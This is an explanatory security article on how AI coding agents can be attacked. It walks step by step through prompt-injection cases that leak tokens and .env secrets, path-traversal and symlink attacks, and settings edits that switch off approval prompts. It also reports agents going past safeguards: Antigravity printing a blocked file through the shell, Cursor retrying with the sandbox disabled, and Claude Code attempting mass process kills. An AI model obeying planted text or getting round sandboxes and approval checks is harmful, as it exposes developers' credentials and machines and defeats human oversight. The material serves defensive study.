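# How AI coding agents can be made to read secrets, open files outside the project and run destructive commands

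## How a coding agent reads files and runs commands

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and fetch web pages. A developer types a request in ordinary language ("fix the failing login test"), and the agent finds the relevant code, changes it and runs the tests, usually on the developer's own machine. The best-known products are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, and GitHub Copilot, which runs in editors such as Microsoft's VS Code.

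*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) divides the history of AI coding tools into generations: from 2020 the tools completed code as a programmer typed, from 2022 chat assistants wrote it on request, and since 2024 agents have had access to the file system, the web and the shell, which is the program that executes typed commands. With the older tools, a bad suggestion had no effect until a person used it, but an agent may run a bad command before anyone has checked it.

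Most professional developers now work with agents. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) surveyed more than 15,000 of them between May and July 2026 and found that 90% used a coding agent at work at least weekly and 68% used one daily. In the same survey, 39% used Claude Code (up from 18% in January), 21% used Copilot and 16% used Codex. JetBrains sells such tools, though it reweighted the sample to correct for familiarity with its products. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found a lower figure, with 59% using agents at work in April 2026, up from 31% the year before. Its 1,100 respondents included students, academics and executives, which probably explains part of the gap. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), based on more than 30,000 responses, gives 66% among those who use AI.

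### One request, step by step

GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, a 2025 security assessment of Copilot's agent mode, traces what happens in the system when a developer asks the agent what a particular issue says. An issue is a bug report or request on a project's web page, and on a public project outsiders can usually post one.

Along with the user's question, VS Code sends the model relevant files from the open project, information about the user and the files in use, and a definition of every available tool. The model replies with a tool call, in this example a structured request to fetch the issue. VS Code carries out the call, adds the issue's text to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model, which produces either another tool call or a final answer.

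Summarizing an issue takes a round or two, but fixing the bug it describes can take dozens, because the agent has to search for the function, read the file, edit it, run the tests, read the error and edit again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides this cycle into three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

The model produces text and has no direct access to the disk. The surrounding program may or may not act on that text, so a rule about what the agent may do is binding only if the program enforces it. According to Anthropic, instructions in a Claude Code prompt change what the model attempts, but the program's permission rules determine what it can do. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* likewise warns developers that instructions "guide the model; they aren't an enforcement boundary."

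### Why planted text can work as an instruction

When VS Code sends a request, it labels each message as a system message (the standing instructions that come with the product), the user's words or tool output. But according to GitHub, software on the server combines all these messages into a single text prompt before the model processes them.

Other software can avoid this. A program that looks up a customer in a database can send the query and the customer's name separately, so that the database will not execute the name, whatever it contains. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents have no such structural boundary, because the developer's prompts, the project's files and live data from outside all enter as one stream. The model relies mostly on its training to tell them apart. Researchers have proposed training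 models to rank the system message above the user's request, and the user's request above anything a tool returns. Maloyan and Namiot judge that this reduces attacks without eliminating them. The ranking is a learned tendency, and an attacker can keep looking for wording that defeats it.

Prompt injection is text from an outsider that an agent reads while working and the model treats as an instruction. Security researchers often call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from hostile text typed directly into the chat. The attacker needs little access. The weakest adversary in Maloyan and Namiot's classification can post an issue or publish a web page, but has no access to private repositories or the system message. The text can be in a code comment, a README file, a package's configuration or a rules file, where a project records its standing instructions for agents. It can even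 be in a filename. Liu and colleagues cite a flaw in the Windsurf editor, which added filenames to the prompt.

The same group measured what agents did with poisoned rules files. Their test program, AIShellJack, contained 314 hostile texts. It gave Cursor and Copilot normal coding tasks in five real codebases and recorded the commands the agents ran. Attack success rates ranged from 41% to 84%. The models dated from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a current model would comply. The more lasting finding is that the agents created user accounts, changed authentication settings and scheduled commands to run again later, whereas a chatbot misled by planted text produces a wrong answer that the reader can reject.

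### The tools, and which of them ask first

Tools differ in the damage they can do and in whether a person sees the call beforehand. Anthropic's *Tools reference* lists the defaults for Claude Code in Manual mode, the setting in which the developer answers the approval prompts. The main ones, for work inside the project folder, are these:

| Tool | What it does | Approval prompt? |
| --- | --- | --- |
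| File search | Finds files by name or by the text in them | No |
| File read | Puts a file's contents into the conversation | No |
| File edit | Changes a file on disk | Yes |
| Shell | Runs commands, including other programs | Yes, except for a set of read-only commands |
| Web fetch | Requests a web address and returns the content | Yes |
| Web search | Returns search results | Yes |

Outside tool servers, which usually follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), add to this list by connecting the agent to services such as GitHub or a company database. In 2025 VS Code always prompted the user before running a tool from one of these servers, but not before running its own file-reading tool. GitHub explains that a prompt for every call would be tedious.

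So file contents can enter the conversation without anyone deciding that they should, and they often leave the machine too, since the model usually runs on its provider's servers. Claude Code's search and read tools run without a prompt inside the project folder and prompt the user for a path outside it. Shell commands that list a directory or print a file belong to a read-only set, which Anthropic lets run without a prompt in every mode, even outside the project, unless an optional setting is changed.

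In Anthropic's example, the prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and four possible answers: yes, yes without asking again for similar commands, yes with a switch to automatic review, or no. Choosing "Don't ask again" creates an allow-rule, a saved setting that lets a class of tool calls run without asking the user. For a shell command, the program writes the rule to a settings file, and the rule applies in later sessions anywhere in the same repository. For file edits, the permission ends with the session.

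An approval can also cover something other than what the developer has in mind. Microsoft explains that when a developer approves a web fetch in a Copilot session, the approval permits contact with the address, and the developer gets no second prompt to review the page before the model uses it. Text planted in the page can therefore reach the model before the developer sees it. An edit may also already be on disk by the time the developer reviews it. Even at the level Microsoft calls "Manual permissions", rules and saved approvals can let calls through without a prompt.

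In April 2026, 63% of respondents to a Stack Overflow survey said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. In August, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans began to start in Auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In this mode, a second model allows or blocks the agent's tool calls in place of the developer, so the prompts have largely gone for many users. Users can still switch back to Manual mode.

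### The agent has the developer's rights

When a local agent runs a command, the operating system ordinarily treats the command as the developer's own, because the agent has no separate account with narrower rights. Microsoft says that agents act with the access available to their session, and that credentials apply wherever the tools run. On a laptop, the agent can therefore open every file that the developer can open and use every service to which the developer's programs are logged in, unless a sandbox (limits that the operating system enforces on files and network addresses) restricts it. The project folder is a boundary for the agent's file tools because the program checks paths against it, but the operating system treats it like any other folder.

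Developers' machines hold many access tokens, which are secret strings that let anyone who has them use an account or service. Programs need these tokens to log in without a person present, so many are stored in configuration files. Copilot's own GitHub token was in one, and in 2025 a planted issue could make the agent read the token and send it away. Projects often keep other secrets, such as passwords and keys for the software under development, in a file named .env. This file is often inside the project folder, where the agent can read it without approval. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* uses .env as an example of a file that a developer can block with a deny rule.

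Environment variables can also hold secrets. A program receives these named values when it starts and normally passes them on to the programs it starts, so a token stored this way can reach every command the agent runs. Claude Code treats the command that lists running processes as read-only but, as a partial safeguard, prompts the user when the command's options could print those processes' variables. Secrets are also found in key folders, especially .ssh in the home directory, which holds the private keys for logging in to other machines. Cloud providers' command-line tools keep credentials in similar folders.

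An attacker does not need to know which of these a developer has. In one test by Liu and colleagues, the planted text told the agent only to find local cloud credentials. The agent began by scanning the whole disk, which was slow, and then narrowed the search to the home directory. Whoever writes ordinary malware has to foresee such details, but here the agent worked them out itself.

### Planted text, mistakes and unread approvals

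A coding agent can leak a token or delete a folder because it follows an attacker's instruction, and each tool call in such an attack can look like normal work when taken alone. It can also choose a harmful action by mistake during a legitimate task. Anthropic describes two such mistakes from its own staff's use of Claude Code. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In the other, it tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The automatic reviewer stopped the agent both times. Neither case involved a planted instruction, so a model that perfectly resisted prompt injection could have made the same mistakes.

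When users approve an action without reading it, they let through a tool call that planted text or a mistake has already produced. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files and 36% for access to the internet and connected services. The sample was not representative, and people may overestimate or underestimate how often they do this. Reviewing the finished code does not make up for an unread approval, because a command can delete data and a file read can expose a secret without leaving any trace in the code.

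People disagree about what should prevent all this. Some would rely on the developer to approve each risky action, some on the model to refuse planted instructions, and some on the machine to limit what an agent can do, whatever the model attempts or the developer approves. Products already combine all three, so the disagreement is mainly over which safeguard has to hold when the others fail.

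## How a planted instruction can leak an access token

In May 2025 a GitHub researcher showed that asking Copilot about a bug report could leak the user's GitHub token. The attack worked on Copilot Chat, the VS Code extension that contains Copilot's agent mode, and the user saw no approval prompt for the harmful tool calls. GitHub has since fixed the flaws and published how the attack worked, so readers can trace the token from the disk to an outside server and see which check failed at each step.

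### The leak in VS Code, step by step

Tools in VS Code can show the user a confirmation message before they run, and some, such as the one that installs extensions, always do. GitHub describes these messages as the primary defense against prompt injection. The researcher therefore looked for a harmful action that the model could complete using only tools that ran without a message.

The attacker first posts an issue that contains instructions for the model. When the user asks Copilot what the issue says, the model calls the tool that fetches it. Any approval prompt at this point would only concern an issue the user asked to see, so it would not look suspicious.

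The text of the issue then entered the conversation as tool output. GPT-4o, the model in the test, followed the planted instruction instead of summarizing the issue, and called the file-reading tool on a configuration file where Copilot stores the user's GitHub token. VS Code did not ask the user for approval, because at the time it allowed automatic reads even of files outside the project folder. The token was now in the conversation, but it had not yet been sent to the attacker.

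The model sent the token to the attacker by calling a second tool, which fetches web pages. Fetching a page also sends data to the server that hosts it. A web address contains the server's name, usually followed by a path and sometimes by extra values. The request sends the path and values to the server, where its owner can record them. The planted text directed the model to put the token at the end of an address on the researcher's server, so the request delivered the token regardless of what the page contained.

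At this step, VS Code's fetch tool needed the user's confirmation unless the address was on a list of trusted sites, which by default contained the developer's own machine and several Microsoft and GitHub sites. But VS Code compared the address with a text pattern, when it should have extracted the server's name and compared only that with the list. The pattern also accepted addresses in which a trusted site's name appeared only in the path. Anyone who runs a server can choose the paths on it, so an attacker could put GitHub's name in a path on their own server and pass the check.

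The planted text also included an instruction to end the answer with a reassuring sentence. The user would not have received the summary, but nothing in the answer would have shown that a token had left the machine.

The researcher later found another way to send the token that did not depend on the faulty pattern. VS Code has a built-in Simple Browser, which developers use to test websites running on their own machines. Its description mentioned only local sites, but the agent could also open outside addresses in it without a confirmation prompt. When the researcher planted a new issue, the model read the same file and opened an address containing the token.

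VS Code ran the model at a temperature of 0, which makes its answers to the same prompt more consistent. This is useful for coding, but GitHub points out that it also makes a successful attack more likely to work again.

### What GitHub changed

GitHub and the VS Code team stopped the fetch tool from relying on the list of trusted sites, which was meant for a different purpose. The tool now needs the user's confirmation for any new address, wherever the request came from, and the prompt includes a security warning. Simple Browser also prompts the user before it opens a new address. VS Code now also prompts the user before the agent reads or writes anything outside the project folder or the files the user has open.

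With these changes, the original attack would trigger two prompts, one for the configuration file and one for the web address. If the secret were inside the project folder, such as in an .env file, only the web address would trigger a prompt. In both cases the model still reads the planted text and may obey it, but the secret no longer leaks without the developer's approval.

Users can also see a list of all the tools and choose which ones the model may use, and organizations can forbid agent mode or outside tool servers by policy. Switching off the fetch tool and the built-in browser closes both routes in this case, but the agent can no longer use them to look things up on the web, and shell commands can still reach the network.

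### The three conditions for a leak

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", described the general pattern behind these attacks in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (June 16, 2025). An agent can leak data if it has access to private data, reads content that an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta.

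Removing any one of three conditions prevents the leak: the agent reads text from outsiders, which an attacker can use to direct it, it can reach a secret, and it can send data out. In the VS Code case, the issue contained the untrusted text, the configuration file held the secret, and the agent could send the secret out through the fetch tool or Simple Browser.

None of these conditions is a defect in itself, because developers want an agent to read bug reports, use the project's settings and look up documentation. A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is GitHub's tool server for agents, which could read public issues, open private repositories and create pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that exposed the private data. Users also combine tools from different makers, so no single vendor can check what the combination allows.

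Willison says in *The Summer of Johann* (August 2025) that keeping all untrusted text away from a coding agent is unrealistic, given how people use these tools. Even a developer who never lets the agent browse the web will usually have it read packages that other people wrote.

In posts tagged *lethal-trifecta*, Willison recommends that any credentials an agent can see belong to test accounts with strict spending limits. An attacker can still steal such a credential but cannot do much with it. This works for a cloud account that the developer set up for testing, but less well for the token that Copilot needs to log in to GitHub.

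Willison considers the agent's ability to send data out the easiest of the three to restrict without making the agent much less useful, and he observed in 2025 that vendors usually fixed leaks by restricting it. OpenAI did this for ChatGPT in June 2026 with Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing network requests. OpenAI states that planted text can still appear in what ChatGPT processes and affect its answers.

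The test covers only theft, since a planted instruction to delete a folder needs neither a secret nor a way to send data out. It identifies what an attacker could do but doesn't measure how often a model would obey. A condition counts as removed only if the agent lacks that ability. An approval prompt leaves the ability in place and adds a decision by the developer, so by this test VS Code still met all three conditions after its repairs whenever a developer clicked "allow".

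### Ways out in other products

To prevent leaks, a vendor has to block every route by which data can leave, and researchers have kept finding more. In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, published a report on an AI tool every day. By the middle of the month he had covered Codex, Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Google's Jules and several others. Later that year Ari Marzouk finished a six-month investigation of coding tools. According to Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'*, he found more than thirty vulnerabilities, with some in every tool he tested.

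In Windsurf, a coding editor based on VS Code, an attacker could leak data through the agent's web fetch tool, which never needed the user's approval. For Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*, Rehberger planted text at the start of a source file and then had the agent analyze the file. The agent read the project's .env file and sent the contents out in a web request. Rehberger reported this flaw on May 30, 2025, along with a leak through images. Windsurf acknowledged the report within days but did not answer his later questions. After three months he published the findings, withholding the planted text because the flaws were still unfixed. Windsurf then told him that it would work on fixes, but gave no date.

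Data can leak through an approved site even when the program checks the server's name correctly. Claude Code's fetch tool used to request any page on huggingface.co, the site of Hugging Face, where anyone can publish AI models, without a prompt. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that planted text could direct the agent to request files from the attacker's own pages on the site. Hugging Face counts these requests as downloads, so the attacker could have received a coded message through the download counts without needing a server. INCIBE published the entry on June 23, 2026 and rated the flaw as medium in severity. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54316* lists versions 0.2.54 through 2.1.162 as affected, so the flaw was in the product for most of its history.

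Another attack got past a stricter rule in the ordinary Claude chat app. To stop the model from writing a secret into an address, Anthropic restricted the app's fetch tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a pretext for the model to look up the user's profile letter by letter. The model spelled out the user's name by following these links, without composing any address itself. By the time Willison described the attack in July 2026, Anthropic had stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages. It did not pay Paul a reward because, it said, its own staff had already found the problem.

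Images can leak data without any tool call, so an approval prompt for tools does not cover them. When a chat window displays an image from the web, the program requests it from the address given in the model's answer, and this address can contain a secret. Cursor had this problem in Mermaid, a component that draws diagrams from text. In Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE*, Rehberger found that Cursor would request an outside image included in such a diagram. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54132*, published on August 1, 2025, lists Cursor versions below 1.3 as affected.

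Two months later, GCVE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025), an entry in another vulnerability database, described a leak through images in the same diagrams in Cursor versions up to 1.6. Cursor's maker, Anysphere, fixed it in version 1.7, according to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-61589*. The first fix had evidently left some way for diagrams to load outside images.

Name lookups are a less obvious way to leak a secret. Before a computer contacts a server by name, it uses the domain name system (DNS) to translate the name into a numeric address. A lookup for any name that ends in the attacker's domain can reach a name server that the attacker runs. If the secret is part of the name, the lookup delivers it to the attacker, even if the computer never connects to anything afterwards.

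In 2025 Claude Code had a built-in list of shell commands it could run without approval. The list included ping, which tests whether another machine responds, and three commands that look up domain names, perhaps because these change nothing on the developer's machine. Rehberger found the list in the program's code and asked Claude which of the commands an attacker could misuse. Claude refused his first, more direct attempts at an attack, so he disguised what the command was for. He reports in Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* that text planted in a source file then made the agent take a key from an .env file and send it out in a lookup.

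Rehberger reported the flaw on May 26, 2025, and Anthropic fixed it by June 6. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), users with automatic updates received the fix.

Giving an agent control of a browser combines several of these problems. In November 2025 the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated a leak in Antigravity, Google's coding editor, using a web page that posed as a guide to connecting with business software and contained instructions in type one pixel high. The agent, which ran on Google's Gemini model, gathered code and cloud credentials from the project. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it then sent them out through a browser subagent, a helper that operates the browser for the main agent.

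Two of Antigravity's checks should have prevented this. By default, its file tools would not open files excluded from version control, including the .env file that held the credentials. When this check blocked the agent, it printed the file with a shell command instead. The browser was supposed to open only approved sites, but the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can set up an address and record the requests sent to it. According to Willison, Google classed leaks through the browser agent as known issues that it was working to fix, and did not pay rewards for reports of them. Another researcher said that when he reported a leak through images in the same product, Google called it intended behavior.

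Some of these responses depended on how much a fix would reduce a tool's usefulness. Anthropic took four commands off a list in eleven days and lost almost nothing by doing so. Willison thinks most of the flaws that Rehberger reported and vendors left open were in tools that would have become much less useful without the feature in question. That does not explain Windsurf's response, because an approval prompt for unfamiliar sites would have helped, and VS Code already had one.

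### The embedded browsers of autumn 2026

Many coding tools now include a browser in which the agent can preview the website it is building or read documentation. On October 29, 2026 the company Forever Security published flaws in the browsers of five such tools. Zorz (2026) explains in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* that ordinary browsers treat every page as hostile. A page cannot run commands on the computer, a page stored on the disk cannot read other files there, and only the browser controls what the address bar shows. Each vendor had loosened its browser's restrictions to make it more useful to the agent, and the researchers could break one of these rules in each product.

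| Product | What a page could do | Reported in 2026 | Vendor's response by October 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Codex | Read files anywhere on the disk | July 27 | No reply to the researchers. OpenAI told the press that it was working on a fix |
| VS Code | Read files anywhere on the disk | September 10 | Microsoft declined the report and left the flaw open |
| Claude Desktop | Read files anywhere on the disk | July 23 | Anthropic declined the report but accepted a matching one from another firm. It has not announced a fix |
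| Cursor | Pass a command to the agent | September 10 | Fixed on October 1, without a public notice |
| Copilot | Show a false address | After the fix | GitHub had already fixed it on October 13 |

The dates and responses come from KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026), a German report. KIberblick also checked the vendors' release notes and found no fix in the VS Code release of October 28 or the Codex release of October 29. It notes that Forever Security sells software for monitoring AI agents, so its publication also serves as advertising, although the technical account is detailed enough to follow.

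The attack on files starts with a project that looks like an ordinary financial report. The developer asks the agent to set it up according to its README, and the agent offers a link to a page in the project. When the developer clicks it, the page opens in the embedded browser and runs a script that reads files. On the researchers' own machine, the script collected SSH keys, .env files and access tokens for npm, a service that distributes JavaScript packages, and sent them to an outside server without any visible sign.

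VS Code and Claude Desktop tried to confine a local page to its project folder, but they applied the check only to the page itself, not to the background scripts, called web workers, that a page can start. Codex had no folder check.

All three of Willison's conditions are present here, but the model does much less than it did in the Copilot leak. The script reads the files and sends them away, while the agent only helps set up the project, as the developer asked, and supplies the link. Even a model that ignored every planted instruction could supply that link. The developer is also used to trusting the assistant that supplies it. In an ordinary browser, the same page would have had far less access to the disk.

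The outcome of the Cursor attack did depend on which model the agent used, according to the researchers. Cursor's browser let any website put text into the box where the developer writes requests to the agent. A prepared page showed a harmless-looking setup button with a command for the agent hidden behind it, and pressing Enter once approved the command. Cursor's sandbox blocked the command at first, but the agent tried again with the sandbox switched off, though Zorz reports that nothing on the page had told it to. In the test the command only opened the Calculator app, but an attacker could have started any program with the developer's full rights, including one that collects tokens.

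In Copilot's browser, an attacker's page could make the address bar show the address of GitHub's login page. According to KIberblick, the agent also received the false address. A developer who typed a password into the page would have given it to the attacker without the agent reading any file.

Microsoft and Anthropic both justified their refusals by pointing to Workspace Trust, the prompt in which developers state whether they trust a project folder. One reasonable argument for this position is that developers who trust a project usually go on to run its tests and build scripts, which have the developer's permissions and can read the disk without a browser. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research for Forever Security, answered that developers have no real choice, because an agent is unusable in a project they have not trusted. He told Zorz that in practice "that prompt provides zero protection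 to the user." GitHub's own description of VS Code in 2025 supports his point about untrusted projects. It recommends opening unfamiliar projects in restricted mode, which disables Copilot Chat.

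## How an agent reaches files outside the project

The GitHub token that Copilot leaked was in a configuration file outside the project folder, and VS Code now prompts the user before its agent opens such a file. The prompt helps only if the program detects that the file is outside. The model requests a file by its path, the text the operating system uses to find it, and the program has to work out from the path where the file really is. If it gets this wrong, the agent can reach a file outside the permitted folder, which security researchers call path traversal.

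### Three paths that a simple check accepts

Suppose Ana opens the folder /home/ana/shop for her coding agent. The simplest check treats a file as part of the project if its path begins with the characters "/home/ana/shop". This check correctly accepts /home/ana/shop/cart.py and rejects /home/ana/taxes.pdf, but it also accepts all of these:

| Path the model requests | Result of the simple check | True location |
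| --- | --- | --- |
| /home/ana/shop/../private/keys.txt | Inside | /home/ana/private/keys.txt |
| /home/ana/shop-old/.env | Inside | /home/ana/shop-old/.env, in a different folder |
| /home/ana/shop/notes.txt, a link | Inside | /home/ana/private/keys.txt |

In a path, ".." means "go up one folder", so the path in the top row leads into the shop folder and straight back out. The folder shop-old passes only because its name starts with "shop". The file notes.txt is a symbolic link, an entry that contains only the path of another file. When a program opens the link, the operating system opens the other file instead. Git, the version control system that most projects use, stores links with a project's other files, so Ana can receive an attacker's link when she downloads a project.

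A programmer can patch the simple check by rejecting any path that contains ".." and requiring a slash after "shop". This fixes the top two rows, but the check still accepts /home/ana/shop/notes.txt, because nothing in the path's text shows that it is a link. Commey (2026), in *Names Are Not Objects*, tested an agent with a similar text check, which accepted only relative paths without "..". Still, 11 of 15 scripted attacks on the file system succeeded.

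Removing ".." from a path by editing its text can also give the wrong location. Suppose /home/ana/shop/photos is a link to the folder /srv/media/2026. A program that deletes ".." and the name before it will shorten /home/ana/shop/photos/../list.txt to /home/ana/shop/list.txt. Linux and macOS follow the link before they go up a folder, so they open /srv/media/list.txt.

### The 2025 path flaw in Claude Code

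Early versions of Claude Code could open files outside the folder in which the developer had started the agent (CVE-2025-54794). The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-pmw4-pwvc-3hx2* (2025), attributes the flaw to matching the beginning of the path instead of comparing fully resolved paths. An agent started in a folder named shop could therefore open files in a neighbouring folder named shop-old.

The attacker needed a way to put text in front of the model and a folder whose name began with the full name of the project folder. That folder could already exist, or the attacker could find a way to create it. In Ana's case, planted text could direct the agent to the .env file in shop-old, and the program would treat that file as part of the project. An old copy of a project could plausibly contain a working password, but an attacker who had never seen Ana's disk would have to guess the folder's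 name or get the agent to look for it.

Elad Beber of the security firm Cymulate reported the flaw, and Anthropic fixed it in version 0.2.111. When the advisory came out on August 4, 2025, Anthropic had already forced users of all versions before 1.0.24 to update, so no current user was exposed. NVD's *CVE-2025-54794 Detail* (2025), the US government's record, classes the flaw as path traversal and lists GitHub's severity score of 7.7 out of 10. The government's own analysts had not scored it.

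### A check that works

A reliable check finds the real file before it makes a decision:

1. Make the path absolute. If the model gives a relative path such as "cart.py", add the project folder in front of it. Expand any shorthand, such as "~" for the home directory.
2. Resolve every link and every ".." in the order that the operating system would. Do the same for the project folder, which may itself be behind a link. If the agent wants to create a new file, resolve the part of the path that already exists and reject ".." in the rest.
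3. Compare the two results folder by folder. The file is inside only if its path starts with every folder name in the project's path, each one complete.
4. Open the same resolved path that passed the check. If it now leads to a different file, refuse.

Step 2 turns two of Ana's three paths, the ".." path and the link, into /home/ana/private/keys.txt. In step 3, "home" and "ana" match, but "private" does not match "shop". The third path fails the same comparison because folder names must match in full, and "shop-old" only partly matches "shop".

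Step 4 is easy to overlook because checking a path and opening it are separate operations. Between them, another program can replace an ordinary folder with a link, so that the approved path leads somewhere else. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Even without such interference, a program can use a path it never checked. *RCE in VSCode Copilot Chat* (ahacker1, 2026) describes a Copilot tool that checked one path and then wrote to another.

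Commey built a broker, a program that handles all of the agent's file requests. Its first version protected only the last part of the path against a swap, so a script could still swap a folder higher up. The corrected version starts from the project folder and goes down one folder at a time, refusing any link. Before reading a file, it also confirms that the file's inode number, which identifies it on the disk regardless of its name, matches the one recorded during the check. As a separate defense, the broker stops the programs it starts from launching others, so none can keep running and make the swap later. The swap worked in all ten trials with both defenses off, but never when either was on.

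### Links and other second names

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents, seven of which had file tools. Only one of those seven correctly handled links that pointed outside the project.

Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published a year later on July 8, 2026, describes the same attack on six assistants: Amazon Q Developer, Claude Code, Augment, Cursor, Google's Antigravity and Windsurf. The attacker prepares a project in which a file that looks like project settings is actually a link to a sensitive file in the home directory, such as the list of keys that may log in to the machine. The README contains instructions to change the settings file. When the developer tells the agent to follow the README, the agent writes the attacker's text through the link into the sensitive file.

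The six tools differed in what they showed the developer. Augment read and wrote through links without asking for approval. Windsurf and Amazon Q wrote to the disk first and offered to undo the change afterwards. Cursor and Antigravity waited for approval, but showed the path of the link, not the file it pointed to. Claude Code's approval prompt also named only the link, even though the model's visible reasoning had identified the real target, so a developer who read the prompt carefully could still have approved access to the wrong file.

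Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their products. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but had not released a fix when Wiz published. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had agreed to trust the folder and had then approved the edit. It later told Wiz that Claude Code had included a warning about links since version 2.1.32, released on February 5, 2026, nine days before the report. That is hard to reconcile with Wiz's finding, which lists a later version, 2.1.42, but both companies agree that current versions give the warning. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* points out that Wiz belongs to Google. Wiz nevertheless rated the flaw in Google's Antigravity as critical.

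The same confusion can defeat a rule that blocks a single file. If Ana forbids her agent to read .env but the project contains a link to it called sample.txt, a program that compares only the requested name with the rule will let the agent read the secret. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2025-59829* (October 2025) reports that Claude Code had this flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25724* describes a flaw of the same kind that lasted until version 2.1.7, in early 2026, so the first repair seems to have left a gap, as with Cursor's diagrams.

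Resolving links does not catch every second name for a file. A hard link is another name for the same file and has no path inside it to follow. Commey's broker counts a file's names and, if there is more than one, asks a person before letting the agent read it. Letter case is also a problem on a Mac, which by default treats .ENV and .env as the same file. A file the agent creates keeps whatever capitals the model used, and in an early version of the broker, no rule applied to a settings file whose folder name was in capitals. The broker now ignores case when comparing names.

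With these repairs, none of the 15 file attacks succeeded against the broker, which blocked ten and held five for a person to decide. Commey designed both the attacks and the defense, so the result shows that the approach can work but is weak evidence about attacks Commey did not think of. While building and testing the broker, Commey found eight flaws in it. In seven of them, the broker itself checked a name and then acted on something else.

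### The shell can open the same file

The protections described so far cover only the agent's file tools. When the model calls a file tool, it passes the path as a separate value that the program can check. A shell command is a line of text that other programs interpret, and it may not include the path. If the agent writes a test that opens /home/ana/private/keys.txt and then runs the test suite, the command doesn't mention that file, but the operating system lets the test open it because Ana has permission to.

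Antigravity's agent got around a blocked .env file by printing it from the shell. Several products make this easy by letting commands that only read files run without approval. Two of the eight agents that Lee and colleagues examined allowed the standard command for printing a file to run this way by default. One of the two had no file tools to guard and did all its reading through the shell.

A program that inspects commands before they run has to interpret them exactly as the shell will. The shell allows several commands on one line, separated by special characters, and Lee and colleagues tested whether each agent checked for these characters. Two agents asked the user whenever a special character appeared, four checked for only some of the characters, and two did not check at all. One of those four also looked for an allowed command's name anywhere in the line, so a different command could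 get through if the line included a comment containing that name.

Even a command that the program has read correctly can do more than its name suggests. `git diff`, which compares versions, is normally harmless, but Commey notes that one option makes it read files outside the project and another makes it write its output to a file. A program can refuse particular options, but that does not help with an interpreter such as Python, whose argument can be any program. Commey concludes that no check on arguments can make an interpreter safe. In the same tests, a list of allowed tools and commands stopped only 3 of 21 attacks that worked by running programs. Only the operating system can enforce a limit on both the file tool and the shell, because both open files through it.

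### When writing a settings file runs a command

An agent can also do harm by writing to a file that is really inside the project. Editors and other developer tools read settings from the project folder, and some of those settings determine which commands run or which actions need approval. A path check correctly allows the write, and the damage occurs when another program uses the file.

Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* describes how Rehberger turned this into control of a developer's machine in 2025. Copilot's agent could create and change files in the project without approval, and VS Code saved the changes to disk immediately. VS Code also had an experimental setting that switched off every approval prompt, and it would accept this setting from a file in the project. The attack went as follows:

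1. The agent reads planted text, which Rehberger put in a source file for his test. A web page or an issue would also have worked.
2. Following the text, the agent adds the setting to the project's settings file, or creates the file if there is none. The user gets no prompt, because this is an edit inside the project.
3. VS Code applies the setting at once, and Copilot stops asking for approval.
4. The agent runs the attacker's shell command with the developer's rights.

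Rehberger opened the Calculator app on Windows and macOS, and then had the agent download malware that connected the machine to a server he controlled. MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773* rates the flaw's severity 7.8 out of 10. Rehberger reported it on June 29, 2025, and at least two other researchers found it independently. Microsoft, which was already tracking the problem, fixed it in its August updates. According to ahacker1, Copilot now needs the user's confirmation before it writes to sensitive settings files, including the one used in this attack.

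This repair depends on a complete list of sensitive files. Rehberger had told Microsoft about other such files, including the one that defines an editor's automatic tasks and the one that lists tool servers and can contain the commands that start them. Many developers use more than one agent, and one agent can rewrite another's settings in the same folder. Rehberger therefore thinks an agent ideally should not change any file until a person has approved the edit, though this would make agents much less convenient.

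These files are also difficult to list by name. Commey points out that Git accepts a folder with any name as a repository if it contains one particular file and two particular subfolders, and a repository's configuration can make Git run commands. Editors likewise recognize a Python environment by its contents and then run the interpreter inside it. In Commey's tests, eight attacks planted a file for a tool outside the agent to use later. All eight succeeded against the list of allowed tools. They also succeeded when Commey added a sandbox around the agent's commands, because the developer's own tools later ran the files outside it. Four of the eight reproduced flaws that researchers had disclosed in real products, three in Cursor and one in Antigravity. Commey's broker, which has rules for the specific files that make a folder executable, blocked three of the attacks and held five for review.

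### How the flaws combine

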